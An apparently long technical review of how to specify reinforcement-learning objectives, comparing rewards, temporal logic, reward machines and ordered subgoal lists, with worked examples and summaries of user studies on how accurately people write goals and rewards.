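In their example, an agent wants to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. On one route, it always bumps once and then reaches the goal. On the other, it reaches the goal without a bump unless it slips, which happens with probability p and leaves it stuck in a bad state forever. The first route never succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the second is always the right choice.

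Now suppose the goal has a reward of 1, each step in a bad state has a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8. The returns are

- certain bump: 0.8 − r
- possible slip: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The agent prefers the second route when r(1 − 5p) is greater than 0.8p. The 5 comes from the discounted penalties for being stuck forever, which add up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. With p = 0.15, the penalty must be above 0.48. Once p reaches 0.2, no penalty works, because a larger r also increases the expected penalty for getting stuck. The user cares only whether there is any bump, but the reward adds up the time spent in bad states.

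Littman and colleagues propose stating the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing events over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The task above can be written as "not bad until goal", which is correct for every value of p. The delivery errand is also easy to write, as "eventually *holding*, and from then on eventually *stamped*, and from then on eventually *delivered*".

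But plain LTL is hard to learn from. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and the agent can choose between a device that never fails and one that fails once in a million steps. The first succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but the agent can't be guaranteed to tell them apart in any fixed number of trials. Littman and colleagues address this with geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. If "always" expires with probability 1% per step, the unreliable device succeeds about 99.99% of the time, so choosing it by mistake barely lowers the chance of success.

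The bump example is a good argument against rewards without memory, but not against rewards in general. A reward machine needs only one bit to record whether a bump has happened. If it gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal with no bumps so far, the first route has a return of 0 and the second has a return of 0.8(1 − p), which ranks the routes correctly for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues similarly explain GLTL's success by saying that the formula adds a bit of memory to the state.

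*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that even for the task "eventually reach b", no discounted reward, even one with memory, is right for all transition probabilities. Suppose one route reaches the goal for certain in 40 steps, and another has a 90% chance of reaching it in 10 and otherwise fails. With γ = 0.99, the certain route has a value of 0.67 and the risky one 0.81, so the agent chooses the route that is less likely to succeed. A γ closer to 1 fixes this case, but the agent would still choose the risky route if the certain one were long enough.

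GLTL has the same bias. If "eventually" expires with probability 1% per step, the certain route succeeds before the deadline 67% of the time and the risky one 81%. The formula can stay the same from one building to the next, but somebody still has to choose the expiry rate, and whether a given rate favours the reliable route depends on the building. For the task of reaching a goal, averaging rewards over an endless run avoids the problem, as Alur and colleagues show with a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the goal is reached.

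Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

### Final goals and rewards

In the same paper as their user study, Rani and colleagues prove two propositions that favour rewards over final goals. The first is that for any possible trace that never visits the same state twice, some reward makes the trace optimal, even if no final goal does.

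The first half of the proof is convincing. Suppose the user wants the robot to go to the office through the lobby, although there is a direct corridor. Any final goal that holds at the end of the long trip also holds at the end of the short one, and in the proof's planning setting the shortest plan is best. So the robot will not go through the lobby, whatever final goal the user gives it.

The second half uses a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one that goes through the lobby but also the one that never leaves the mail room. By the paper's definition, this reward is underspecified, and about as badly as a reward can be. The comparison is also uneven, because goals come with a preference for short plans and the all-zero reward does not. If the planner treated all plans that reach the office as equally good, a final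 goal would allow the lobby route too.

A better proof uses Skalse and Abate's reward. The trace never repeats a state, so each state along it has one wanted action. A reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others makes the wanted trace the only optimal one. However, this doesn't always work for the rewards that Rani and colleagues study, where an action's reward is a sum over the facts that hold at the time. Suppose the robot should turn left if only the lobby light is on or only the corridor light is on, but right if both are on. If turning left gets a reward of 0 in the first two cases, the sum also gives it 0 in the third, where it should get −1.

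The second proposition is that any correct final goal can be converted into a correct reward. The agent gets a positive reward for each goal fact that holds when it takes a special "exit" action, and discounting encourages it to finish quickly. This works for a goal with one fact, but with two, the agent also gets a reward for exiting when only one is true. If the goal is *stamped* and *delivered* and each fact gives a reward of 1, the robot can exit at the desk for 1 or go on to the office for 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it goes on if the office is up to 68 steps away and otherwise exits at the desk. The conversion therefore needs a γ close enough to 1 for the environment, or a single fact that becomes true only when the whole goal is met.

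An ordered sequence can specify the behaviours that a final goal cannot. For the trip through the lobby, the user lists "in the lobby" and then "in the office". A few waypoints are enough if the wanted trace takes the shortest way from each one to the next. At the extreme, the user can list every state along the trace. If the machine advances at most one place per step, no run can finish the list faster than the trace does. This works even for traces that revisit a state, which the proposition excludes, because the machine distinguishes the visits.

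A list of every state is a recording of the behaviour, and it is fragile because a robot that slips and misses one state has to go back to that state. A list also describes only one way of doing the task, so a user who would accept either arrangement of the two doors needs two lists joined by "or".

### What a bare list cannot say

**Trade-offs.** The hand-written reward for the delivery errand subtracted 5 for each collision and 0.1 for each step, so avoiding a collision was worth a detour of about 50 steps. A list of subgoals can't express this trade-off. A single Markov reward can't express every trade-off either. Skalse and Abate prove that if a user ranks policies by a rule that combines several measures, such as speed and safety, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Preferring the fastest policy that keeps expected collisions below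 a limit generally does not amount to one.

A list of subgoals can't express degrees of quality, because a run either completes the list or doesn't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 ways to state objectives, shows that the same limit applies to every LTL formula. When outcomes are certain, a formula can't rank three policies as good, better and best, because each policy either satisfies it or doesn't. Discounting adds a preference for finishing sooner, but a parcel thrown through the door still counts the same as one placed neatly in the same time.

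**Tasks without an end.** A patrol robot has no last subgoal. A reward machine can loop back to its first state and give a reward for each lap, but this favors frequent visits, which may not be what the user asked for. Suppose the robot only has to keep returning forever, no matter how rarely. One policy is certain to visit once a week. Another has a 90% chance of visiting every hour and a 10% chance of breaking down for good. The second policy gets more reward per step on average, even though only the first is certain to meet the requirement. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine based on the reported facts can correctly express "infinitely often" in every environment when the robot maximizes average reward.

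LTL can state such requirements directly, which is why *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive. This holds for requirements that a run either meets or fails. But reward machines can also give graded rewards, and Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL and reward machines can each express objectives that the other can't.

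**Acceptable risk.** A user might be satisfied if 95% of parcels arrive, and prefer the robot to spend its remaining effort on something else. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), like the original SPECTRL work, defines the best policy as the one most likely to succeed, so the robot would accept a much longer trip to go from 95% to 96%. Ordinary rewards can't express a threshold either. Subramani and colleagues explain that if a successful run is worth more than a failed one, a higher chance of success is always better, and if it isn't, the agent has no reason to succeed.

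**Abilities.** The instruction "Always be able to return to the start" is about what the robot could do, whether or not it ever returns. Skalse and Abate show that an instruction like this can be written as a Markov reward in any particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments. LTL can't express it, because LTL formulas describe only what actually happens. A subgoal list would need a detector for the places from which the robot can get back.

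### Constraints, branches and costs

Constraints add prohibitions to the list of subgoals. The egg-and-pickaxe task becomes "no lava until the egg, then no lava until the pickaxe, then no lava until the door". The user has to be careful about how long each prohibition lasts. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that must avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one, and then go to a green one. It walks around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through the barrier to reach green, because the prohibition ends at red. In SPECTRL, Jothimurugan and colleagues let the user attach "ensuring" to the whole task or to one part of it.

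A constraint is either satisfied or violated. If a robot must deliver a parcel without touching anyone, one collision makes the run a failure, and the specification then gives the robot no reason to avoid a second. It also treats a light brush against a sleeve the same as a hard blow. A reward machine can solve both problems by penalizing every collision and every step, with larger penalties for harder impacts, but then somebody has to choose the weights again.

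Limits on risk require more than a change to the machine. Skalse and Abate point to learning algorithms that maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold, which could handle a task such as "as fast as possible, with at least 95% delivered".

Branches allow alternatives, and a reward machine can give a higher reward for the better one. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent gets 1 for bringing back gold and 1.1 for platinum. The extra 0.1 makes the agent prefer platinum, but it also limits how far the agent will go to get it. With γ = 0.99, the agent will walk up to nine extra steps for platinum, but will choose gold if platinum is ten or more steps farther.

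## What extra information does the method need, and what if the sequence is wrong?

The delivery robot's list has only three lines, but someone has to build a stamp detector before software can turn "the parcel bears a stamp" into a reward. Someone also has to specify when a run ends and which rules apply throughout. If a planner writes the list, it also needs a description of how the building works.

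### What somebody has to supply

| Item | For the delivery errand | Usual supplier | Does the hand-written reward need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of facts | *holding*, *stamped*, *delivered*, *clear of people* | User and engineer | Yes, as the events that trigger rewards |
| Detector for each fact | Sensors for the gripper, the stamp, the parcel's position and nearby people | Engineer | Yes |
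| Order | *holding*, then *stamped*, then *delivered* | User or planner | No |
| Conditions throughout | *clear of people* | User | Yes, as a penalty of 5 per collision |
| End condition | Success on delivery, failure if the robot touches somebody | User | Yes, for success |
| Amounts | 1 for completion, and a value for γ | Author of the conversion software | Yes, five amounts and γ |
| Domain model | Three actions, what each requires and changes, and the facts at the start | Domain expert, if there is a planner | No |

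The short list of subgoals saves less work than it appears to. The hand-written reward also relied on detecting a pick-up, a stamp, a delivery and a collision, so the robot needs much the same sensors either way. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that agents can't perceive reward in the world around them, so somebody always has to program it. With a list, the user no longer has to set the five reward amounts but does have to specify an order. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether users find that easier.

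The end condition takes some care because a run can end in failure. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reward machines, Alechina and Logan describe a robot that must bring coffee and mail to an office without stepping on any decorations. Their machine gives a reward of 1 for success and minus infinity for stepping on a decoration. This works if some route is perfectly safe. But if every route carries any risk, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, and the robot can't tell a careful route from a careless one. A reward of 0 for failure solves that problem, but then the robot has no reason to avoid the decorations once it can no longer succeed. So even when a user specifies that something must never happen, someone else still has to choose the reward for failure.

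General rules can keep the domain model short. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2008) used a maze with five rooms, two halls and six flags to collect. They gave the planner a rule for telling which area a position belongs to, the connections between areas, the location of each flag, and two actions: *move* to a neighbouring area and *take* a flag in the same area. A rival method had to list every situation separately, so it needed a table of 448 entries to hold the same knowledge, one for each combination of the seven areas and the 64 possible sets of flags.

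An expert no longer has to write the first draft either. In *Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025), the language model GPT-4o drafted the rules of a key-and-door puzzle, and people then checked and refined them.

### An expert's model of the task

Jewett and Saisubramanian wrote two models of the same simulated world, one detailed and one coarse, so their experiments show how much the detail matters. A small robot with a magnet moves around a walled arena and drags keys, balls and boxes. Each model consists of

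- a set of simplified states;
- a rule that assigns every real situation to one of them;
- a set of large-scale moves and their outcomes;
- a reward for the simplified task, which in the experiments amounts to finding the shortest path.

The grid model divides the arena into squares and records the type and colour of each object. The room model merges connected empty squares into rooms and records only which things are near each other and which doors join the rooms. In both models, the subgoal is the next simplified state on the planner's shortest route, and the robot gets a shaping reward for shortening the rest of that route.

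With the grid model, the robot learned faster than with any of the alternatives. After training on simpler mazes, it completed over 90% of mazes with two or three walls. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time without further training. The network had not been trained on the new colours, but the planner could still calculate which square to send the robot to.

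The room model was good enough for a task in which the robot had to fetch a key and unlock a door. It failed in a U-shaped maze and a maze of lava because each has only one room, so the planner produced almost no intermediate steps. It also failed on the new colours until Jewett and Saisubramanian added the target object's position to the subgoal.

Even the grid model could mislead the planner. A door is narrower than a square, so a robot could be on either side of a locked door and still count as in the door's square. The planner might then send it somewhere it couldn't reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning the strips on either side of the door to the neighbouring squares. They left some smaller errors in place. For example, the robot can slip through a partly open door before the model counts the door as open.

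In theory, errors like these only slow learning. The robot still received its original reward of 1 for finishing the task, and the shaping was potential-based, so Jewett and Saisubramanian proved that even a very inaccurate model leaves the best policy unchanged. If the list is the whole objective, however, there is no original reward to correct errors in it.

### Lists that are stricter than the task

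In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse an agent performs with a needlessly strict list of subgoals in CraftWorld, a grid world based on Minecraft. They wrote a domain model for each of three tasks and used a planner to find every partial-order plan.

| Task | Ways to do it | Partial-order plans | Strict sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
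| Bridge | Make an iron bridge from wood and iron, or a rope bridge from wood and grass | 2 | 4 |
| Gold | Make either bridge, then collect the gold | 2 | 4 |
| Gold or gem | As for gold, or make an axe from a stick and iron and use it to get the gem | 3 | 7 |

The maximally permissive reward machine accepts all the plans for a task. Varricchione and colleagues compared it with machines built from one partial-order plan or one strict sequence. They used ten maps of 41 by 41 squares for each task and trained every agent for 10 million steps. Each step had a reward of −1 with no discounting, so a higher return meant a shorter trip. In all three tasks, the permissive machine gave the highest returns, followed by single partial-order plans and then strict sequences.

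This is because the best plan depends on where the agent starts. In the first bridge map, an iron bridge is quicker from the top half and a rope bridge from the bottom half. Suppose the quicker bridge takes 40 steps, the other takes 60, and the agent starts in each half equally often. An agent limited to one kind of bridge averages 50 steps, while an agent that can choose averages 40. The permissive machine's best policy is never worse than a single plan's, because any run that completes a single plan also completes the permissive machine.

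Varricchione and colleagues give an example from the gold-or-gem task. From one starting point, the quickest solution was to get the gem, which took 60 steps. The agent with the permissive machine found this solution, as did the agent whose only plan was to get the gem. The agent that had to build a rope bridge and collect gold took 63 steps. The agent that had to build an iron bridge couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps, although its plan was valid.

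The permissive machine has two drawbacks. Agents learned more slowly with it, especially in the gold-or-gem task, because they had more possibilities to explore. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

The machine also allows only the plans that the model allows. If the expert doesn't know that grass can be made into rope, no plan will include a rope bridge. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the shortest solution to the real task if the model is "adequate", meaning that a shortest solution passes through all the stages of some plan in an order the plan allows.

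Allowing more plans can also expose mistakes that a single plan would hide. For example, the delivery robot's domain model omits the fact that picking up the parcel removes it from the mail room. The shortest plan is still to pick up, stamp and deliver the parcel. But according to the model, the robot could also pick up the parcel, deliver it unstamped, pick it up again and then have it stamped, and both *stamped* and *delivered* would be true. A machine that includes this plan and uses the model's effects to keep track of the facts would reward the robot for ending the run at the stamping desk with the parcel in its gripper. If a direct corridor connects the mail room to the office in 15 steps, this takes 35 steps instead of 40, so the robot would prefer it.

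### Lists that are wrong

Grzes and Kudenko tested four kinds of plan error in the flag maze. The agent received a reward proportional to the number of flags it carried out of the maze, and the plan only supplied shaping rewards. The shaping potential was the number of the plan step the agent had reached. An agent that left the plan kept the potential of the last plan step it had reached, so exploring brought no penalty.

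The experiments used two learning algorithms: SARSA, which learns only from the steps the agent takes, and DynaQ, which also learns how the maze responds and practises on simulated steps. Without a plan, SARSA did not learn to bring more than one flag in any of ten runs. With a correct plan, it learned to bring all six in some runs. DynaQ averaged 5.4 flags without a plan. With a plan, it brought all six in every run.

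The table shows what happened with faulty plans. The last column, which wasn't part of the experiment, shows what would follow if the plan became a list of subgoals and reward came only from completing the list.

| Error | Result with the plan as a hint | Consequence with the list as the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The planner doesn't know about a door, so the plan is too long | Little harm, as agents learned to use the short cut | The agent still has to visit every room on the list |
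| The plan uses a door that doesn't exist | SARSA did very badly, DynaQ came close to the best result | The agent can finish by another route if it finds one |
| The plan omits a flag | Only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the faulty plan | The agent has no reason to collect the flag |
| The plan collects the flags in a wasteful order | Only DynaQ with an extra potential for each flag did better than the faulty plan | The agent has to follow the wasteful order |

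The unknown door did little harm because the agent could skip from step 6 of the plan to step 9 and collect the shaping reward for all three steps at once. The other errors were harder to overcome. Because the shaping was potential-based, the agents should have recovered with unlimited training, but most didn't within 100,000 episodes. If the list were the objective, even unlimited training would not teach an agent to collect the missing flag, because leaving it behind would be the best policy.

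Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, tested the opposite error in a similar maze by giving agents plans that included flags that didn't exist. With one, two or three imaginary flags, an agent that kept the faulty plan performed worse than one with a correct plan throughout 50,000 episodes. An agent that could revise its knowledge caught up with the correct-plan agent after a few hundred episodes. The results were similar with up to eight imaginary flags.

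The second agent kept a confidence score for each flag, equal to the number of episodes in which it had found the flag divided by the number in which it hadn't. If the score fell below 0.3, the agent searched the room where the flag was supposed to be, trying every action from every position it could reach. If it still didn't find the flag, it deleted the flag from its knowledge and the planner made a new plan. The search required jumping back to earlier positions, so it worked only in simulation.

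*Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs* extends the approach to another kind of simplified model. Efthymiadis and Kudenko call it unrealistic to assume that the knowledge people provide is always correct.

This kind of repair is harder to justify when the list is the objective. The flag agent could safely delete the imaginary flags because its real reward came from the flags it brought to the exit. But suppose the delivery robot's stamping desk has closed. The robot's machine stays in u1, and the robot never gets the completion reward, however long it trains. If it deleted the stamp from the list, it would deliver unstamped parcels. An agent can learn by searching that a listed item doesn't exist, but it can't learn this way which items the list omits. Efthymiadis and colleagues left plans with missing steps or the wrong order to future work.

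### When each stage ignores the next

Even with a correct list, an agent that learns a separate policy for each subgoal may finish one stage in a bad position for the next, as happened with the policy that always went to the nearest coffee machine. In the building with two stamping desks, the stamping policy would go to the desk nearer the mail room, even though using the other desk makes the whole trip five steps shorter.

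Now suppose the near desk is in a room whose door locks behind the robot. The stamping policy still gets its full reward, but the delivery policy fails every time. Training the delivery policy longer won't help, because the mistake happened in the previous stage.

*LTL2Action* (2021) reports an experiment with this kind of trap. The agent could visit only one room because each room's door locked when it entered. Both tasks required going to a blue square first, but the right room depended on where the agent had to go next. A policy given only the next subgoal succeeded in 50% of the tasks, while one given the whole instruction got the maximum reward.

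*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a warehouse robot with the instruction "approach shelf, then pick up hammer". If the robot considers only the first part, it can't determine which shelf to approach.

Robot arms have the same problem even when no door gets locked. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) collects results from several studies. In one, nine grasping policies all completed the first subtask about 95% of the time, but their success on the next subtask ranged from 0% to 78%. In another, changes in what the robot saw at the boundaries between subtasks reduced the success of four policies by 34–67%, and thirty times as many demonstrations didn't eliminate the drop.

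*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) explains how this can happen even when every skill meets its own end condition. Developers train and test each skill from carefully chosen starting positions, but in a real sequence the skill starts wherever the previous one left the robot, the objects and the camera. The paper proposes checking, before moving on, that the current subgoal is true and that the next skill can start from the current situation. For the delivery robot, the second subgoal would become "the parcel bears a stamp and the robot can get out of the room". That requires another detector, and the user or engineer has to foresee the problem.

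Another remedy is to train each skill from the states in which the previous one ends. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains the first skill, runs it many times, saves the simulator's state after each success, and starts the second skill's training from those states. This helps if the next stage is possible but unfamiliar. The delivery robot would get better at the trip from the near desk to the office, but it would still go to the near desk and still be stuck if the door locked.

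Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, instead train several policies for each subgoal and encourage them to end in different states. In their main example, a household robot has to pick up a key, recharge its battery, open a door and reach a spot in the next room. The expert's model of this task contains several mistakes:

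- It allows the robot to use any key, but only one fits.
- It may leave out the battery altogether.
- It assumes the door stays open after the robot passes through, but the door closes.

A robot with one policy for each subgoal takes the nearest key, which is the wrong one. If the model leaves out the battery, the robot opens the door but has no charge left to go through it. The subgoal "door open" is true, and the model treats this state the same as one in which the robot is fully charged.

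To get a variety of end states, Guan and colleagues reward policy z for reaching the subgoal in state s with

R = 1 + α log p(z | s),

where p(z | s) is the estimated probability that a run ending in state s came from policy z, and α sets the strength of the incentive. Suppose there are two policies and α is 1. If both open the door with an empty battery, p is ½ and each gets 1 + log ½, or about 0.31. If one of them recharges first, they end in different states, so p is 1 for each and both get the full reward of 1. The formula keeps the reward above zero, so reaching the subgoal is always better than missing it. A higher-level policy then learns which combination of policies reaches the final goal.

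Guan and colleagues tested this method in the household, a crafting game and a platform game, all with faulty models. In the platform game, a ladder breaks after one use, so a character that climbs down it can't get back up. The expert doesn't know this. If the agent trains only one policy for each subgoal, it learns to take the ladder because that is the easiest way down. If it trains several, some go down through a tube and save the ladder for the return trip. The method solved all the tasks with high success rates, while every alternative failed. One alternative was a single policy for the whole task, with potential-based shaping for each subgoal. This avoided the problems caused by separate stages, but the tasks were too long for the policy to learn.

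The method tolerates many errors in the expert's model, but the model must specify the final goal correctly. At least one successful run must also reach the subgoals in an order that one of the model's plans allows.

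## Do people specify subgoals more accurately than rewards?

No study seems to have asked people to write both an ordered list of subgoals and a reward function for the same task, and then counted the mistakes in each. The closest experiment, by Rani and colleagues, compared rewards with final goals. In its main test, people wrote a correct reward more than twice as often as a correct goal. But the most common mistake in the goals was including intermediate steps, which an ordered list would have allowed.

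### Goals against rewards

Rani and colleagues recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken a course in AI. Each participant watched videos of three tasks and tried to specify an objective that would produce the behaviour in each video, once as a goal and once as a reward. In one task, a robot moved a suitcase to another part of a small workspace. In another, a robot stacked blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car had to pick up a passenger, drop them off elsewhere and keep its battery charged.

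Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one for ending the task. To specify a goal, participants listed the facts the robot should make true. To specify a reward, they filled in a grid with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, entering 50 for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gave the robot 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The grid had roughly 24 to 35 boxes, so filling it in looked harder than listing facts.

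Rani and colleagues scored a reward by calculating the best behaviour under the participant's grid and checking whether it matched the video. They scored a goal by comparing the participant's facts with the correct list. A goal with extra facts was still correct if those facts were true at the end of the video, but it was overspecified, because a smaller goal would have been enough. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of boxes with a nonzero score.

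The scoring slightly favoured rewards over goals. A reward counted as correct but underspecified if it made the behaviour in the video one of several equally good options, while a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. However, only four of the correct rewards were underspecified, and without them rewards would still lead by 17 to 8.

The table shows the results of the main test, two follow-ups and a separate test of how well people could read objectives.

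| Test | Participants | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main test | 15, with three tasks each | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Writing, with videos that showed facts becoming false | 5, with three tasks each | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Writing, with rewards for facts alone | 15, with one task each | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Predicting behaviour | 15, with three tasks each | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

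Rani and colleagues expected people to leave out too much, but in the main test far more of the correct answers contained too much. Only two goals and one reward were as small as possible. This is weak evidence about what users forget in practice, because participants could see every relevant fact on the screen and had just watched the behaviour they had to describe.

### Steps in the wrong place

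Many participants described how the robot did the task when the form asked only for the result. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. A goal that requires the robot both to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down is impossible to achieve.

The paper contradicts itself about how common this was. Its results table labels all 37 wrong goals "Incorrect because gave subset", which would mean participants left facts out. According to the text, 75% of the wrong goals added incorrect facts and hardly any left facts out. The text is more believable because it fits the paper's examples and explains why one of the follow-ups helped. The text gives the share that left facts out as 0.027%, which is impossible with 37 goals. The correct figure is probably 2.7%, which is one goal in 37.

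In an ordered list, "holding the suitcase" followed by "suitcase at the destination" is a correct specification. The first condition has to be true only once, so it can later become false. If putting the facts in order had fixed every goal with incorrect extra facts, about 36 of the 45 goals (80%) would have been correct. The true figure would probably have been lower, since participants would also have had to get the order right, and some of their goals may have contained other mistakes. Rani and colleagues suggest comparing goals and rewards with policy sketches and reward machines in future work, and either comparison would come closer to testing this.

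An impossible goal can also be easier to detect than a wrong reward. A planner can report that no plan exists, and the user can try again. A robot with a wrong reward usually acts anyway, and the user may have to watch it to find out what it does.

In the first follow-up, animations in the videos marked the facts that became false. Correct answers rose from 18% to 73% for goals and from 47% to 67% for rewards, so some participants in the main test may not have noticed that a fact had become false. The follow-up had only five participants, and the difference between goals and rewards was a single answer.

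The second follow-up used only the suitcase task, and participants scored each fact without considering actions. Goals and rewards were now equally accurate. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions in the original grid had helped people write rewards. But rewards were correct more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%), and goals improved even more, although the change was to the reward format. The suitcase task may just have been easier than the other two.

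### What people preferred

Participants strongly preferred goals. In the main test, they took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. They rated the mental demand of goals at 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and reported less effort, time pressure and frustration with goals. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive.

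They did much worse with goals than with rewards, but apparently also thought they had done better, rating their performance at 14.2 with goals and 10.2 with rewards. A designer who chose the format users said they liked would have chosen the one that produced more errors.

The significance tests for time and workload treat all 45 pairs of answers as independent, although each person gave three. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but the difference in time is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. The accuracy figures have the same weakness, because one person who misunderstood the form could give three wrong answers.

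In the prediction test, 15 other people saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right more than 90% of the time with both formats, so the test was probably too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. The small differences in time and mental demand were not statistically significant, though 13 of the 15 found goals easier. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because all the tasks were small and the outcome of every action was certain.

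### Experts writing rewards

People trained in reinforcement learning also make these mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent. The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal was for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

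The participants had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants tried to guide the agent with other values, and 53% submitted a reward that failed for at least one arrangement of the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when the two were in opposite corners.

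One participant submitted these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Not hungry** | 0.5 | 1 |

If the food is far away, the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and never eat. The agent gets 0.5 for nearly every step there, whereas a trip to the food means a long walk back, hungry and thirsty, at −0.05 per step. The rewards look sensible because each improvement in the agent's condition raises the reward.

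Booth and colleagues recorded what the 30 participants said as they worked. Most (83%) chose reward values by judging how good or bad each condition was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

The experts and the novices both wrote down a step towards what they wanted. The novices put "holding the suitcase" in the final goal, which made the task impossible. The experts rewarded "not thirsty", so the agent could keep collecting reward for ever. If "not thirsty" were a subgoal in an ordered list, the agent could complete it by drinking, but would then make no progress until it ate. However, a plain list doesn't suit the feeding task well, because the task has no last step and the aim is to maximise time without hunger.

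Participants tried about four different rewards on average, and in this trial and error some also discarded rewards that could work better than the ones they submitted. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, and retrained agents on all of their rewards using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One person abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 over the whole of training and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

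A reward can suit one algorithm or setting and fail with another. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, the ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost nothing in common with the ranking at 0.8. Software that converts subgoals into rewards has the same problem, but its developers can test the values they choose on many tasks, while a user usually has only one task and a few attempts.

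In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Published rewards also contain serious mistakes. Knox describes a check of nine published rewards for self-driving cars in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Seven of them gave a higher return to a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed than to one that stayed parked. If a car gets 1 for each stretch of road it drives and loses 1 for crashing, a car that drives four stretches and then crashes gets 3, compared with 0 for staying parked.

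In both this study and the main test by Rani and colleagues, 47% of rewards were correct, but the match is a coincidence. The experts' rewards had to work in all 12 layouts of a world with random events, while the novices' rewards had to reproduce one video.

### Steps, rules and goals

A much larger study, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found the same confusion between steps and results. It tested 409 people, about a third of whom had any programming experience. Each person used one of four interfaces to program a simulated household robot for three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone who might be in any room. If a task had random elements, the program had to produce the right result in five simulated runs.

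| Interface | What the user provided | Programs correct | Average length in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A series of actions, with loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 |
| Trigger-action | If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goal-only | Desired conditions, with priorities | 60% | 2.8 |
| Full | Goals, plus the relevant states and actions | 51% | 8.7 |

People wrote correct programs significantly more often with the sequential interface than with the goal-only one. Among those who made mistakes with the goal-only interface, 34% had written a goal for every step of the task instead of describing the result. With the full interface, 38% had done so.

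These results suggest that people find it natural to describe a task in steps, and do so more accurately than they describe an end state. However, the steps in the sequential interface were actions, such as "go to the kitchen", rather than conditions like those in a subgoal list. The study also doesn't show how well people specify numerical rewards, because users of the two goal interfaces marked each goal as high, medium or low priority, and the software converted these into rewards of 5, 3 and 1.

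Goals helped when a task had many possibilities to cover. In one task, a toy could be in any of several rooms, and people did significantly better with goals than with if-then rules because they didn't have to describe the search. Some tasks required loops in the sequential interface, and 37% of the people who got those tasks wrong with it had used no loop. A subgoal list, which Ayalew and colleagues didn't test, might combine the advantages of both formats, since the user gives the order and the robot works out how to search.

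Some of the mistakes would affect subgoals as well, because a person who writes subgoals also has to know what the detectors can detect. The simulated robot had no memory and could sense only the room it was in, so it could tell whether the porch was free of mail only from there. In 20% of the wrong goal-only programs, the goal made sense to the user but not from the robot's point of view.

### Can people choose good subgoals?

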